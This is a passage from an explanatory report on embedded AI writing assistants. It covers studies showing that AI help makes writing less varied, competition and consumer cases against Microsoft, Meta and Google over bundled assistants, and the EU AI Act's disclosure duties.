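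In a 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 293 people wrote very short stories. Some worked unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories written with access to ideas as better on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the unaided ones, by 10.7% with access to one idea and 8.9% with access to up to five. Each writer therefore had good reason to take the help, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

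How suppliers train their models seems to affect how varied their users' writing is. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became less varied when people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had further trained on people's preferences, but not when they wrote with the basic version of GPT-3. Suppliers could presumably train for variety too, but users choosing between two drafts have little reason to reward it. Switching suppliers may not help much, since models from different companies tend to share errors.

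Most office writing wouldn't suffer from sameness. If a thousand firms send the same polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, nobody loses anything. Sameness does more harm in job applications, where employers need to tell applicants apart, and in public consultations, where officials may mistake an argument that a model often produces for a widely held opinion.

### Competition and consumer cases

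Courts and regulators have mostly applied older consumer protection and competition laws to bundled assistants. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over its Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Microsoft had added Copilot and raised the price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 a year. The regulator alleges that Microsoft's messages to about 2.7 million subscribers led them to believe they had to pay more or cancel. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was still available at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds to subscribers who switched to the Classic plan.

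The regulator complains that Microsoft hid the alternative. It doesn't object to Copilot or to a higher price for it. On that view, a supplier may bundle a model with its software as long as it tells customers honestly what their choices are.

In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused its dominant position by placing Meta AI in WhatsApp without users asking for it. The authority was concerned that Meta could win users for its assistant because they already had WhatsApp, regardless of the assistant's quality. In November, it widened the case to cover new terms that would keep other companies' general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp's business service. In December, it ordered Meta to suspend those terms while the investigation continued.

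That month, the European Commission opened its own case about the terms, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026, it told Meta that it intended to order similar temporary measures. Meta responded in March that it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

Letting rivals into WhatsApp gives people more assistants to choose from, but it doesn't give them a way to remove Meta's, so it doesn't help someone who wants no assistant at all. The remedy in the American case over Google's search monopoly has the same limit. In September 2025, the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, but he didn't require an off switch for the AI in Google's own products.

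### The duty to disclose

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule fits a chatbot that might pass for a human customer service agent better than it fits embedded models. It is probably already obvious that a side panel called Copilot is AI, and a model that sorts mail in the background may not count as interacting with anyone. A separate duty requires AI-generated text to be marked in a form that software can detect, but it exempts tools that assist with standard editing, and that exemption may cover many writing suggestions.

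In Pew's June 2025 survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text. But Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a supplier to provide an off switch, publish its model's standing instructions or reveal a commercial interest in what the model recommends. Disclosure may do little on its own, since warnings about bias didn't prevent the shift in users' attitudes in Williams-Ceci's experiments.
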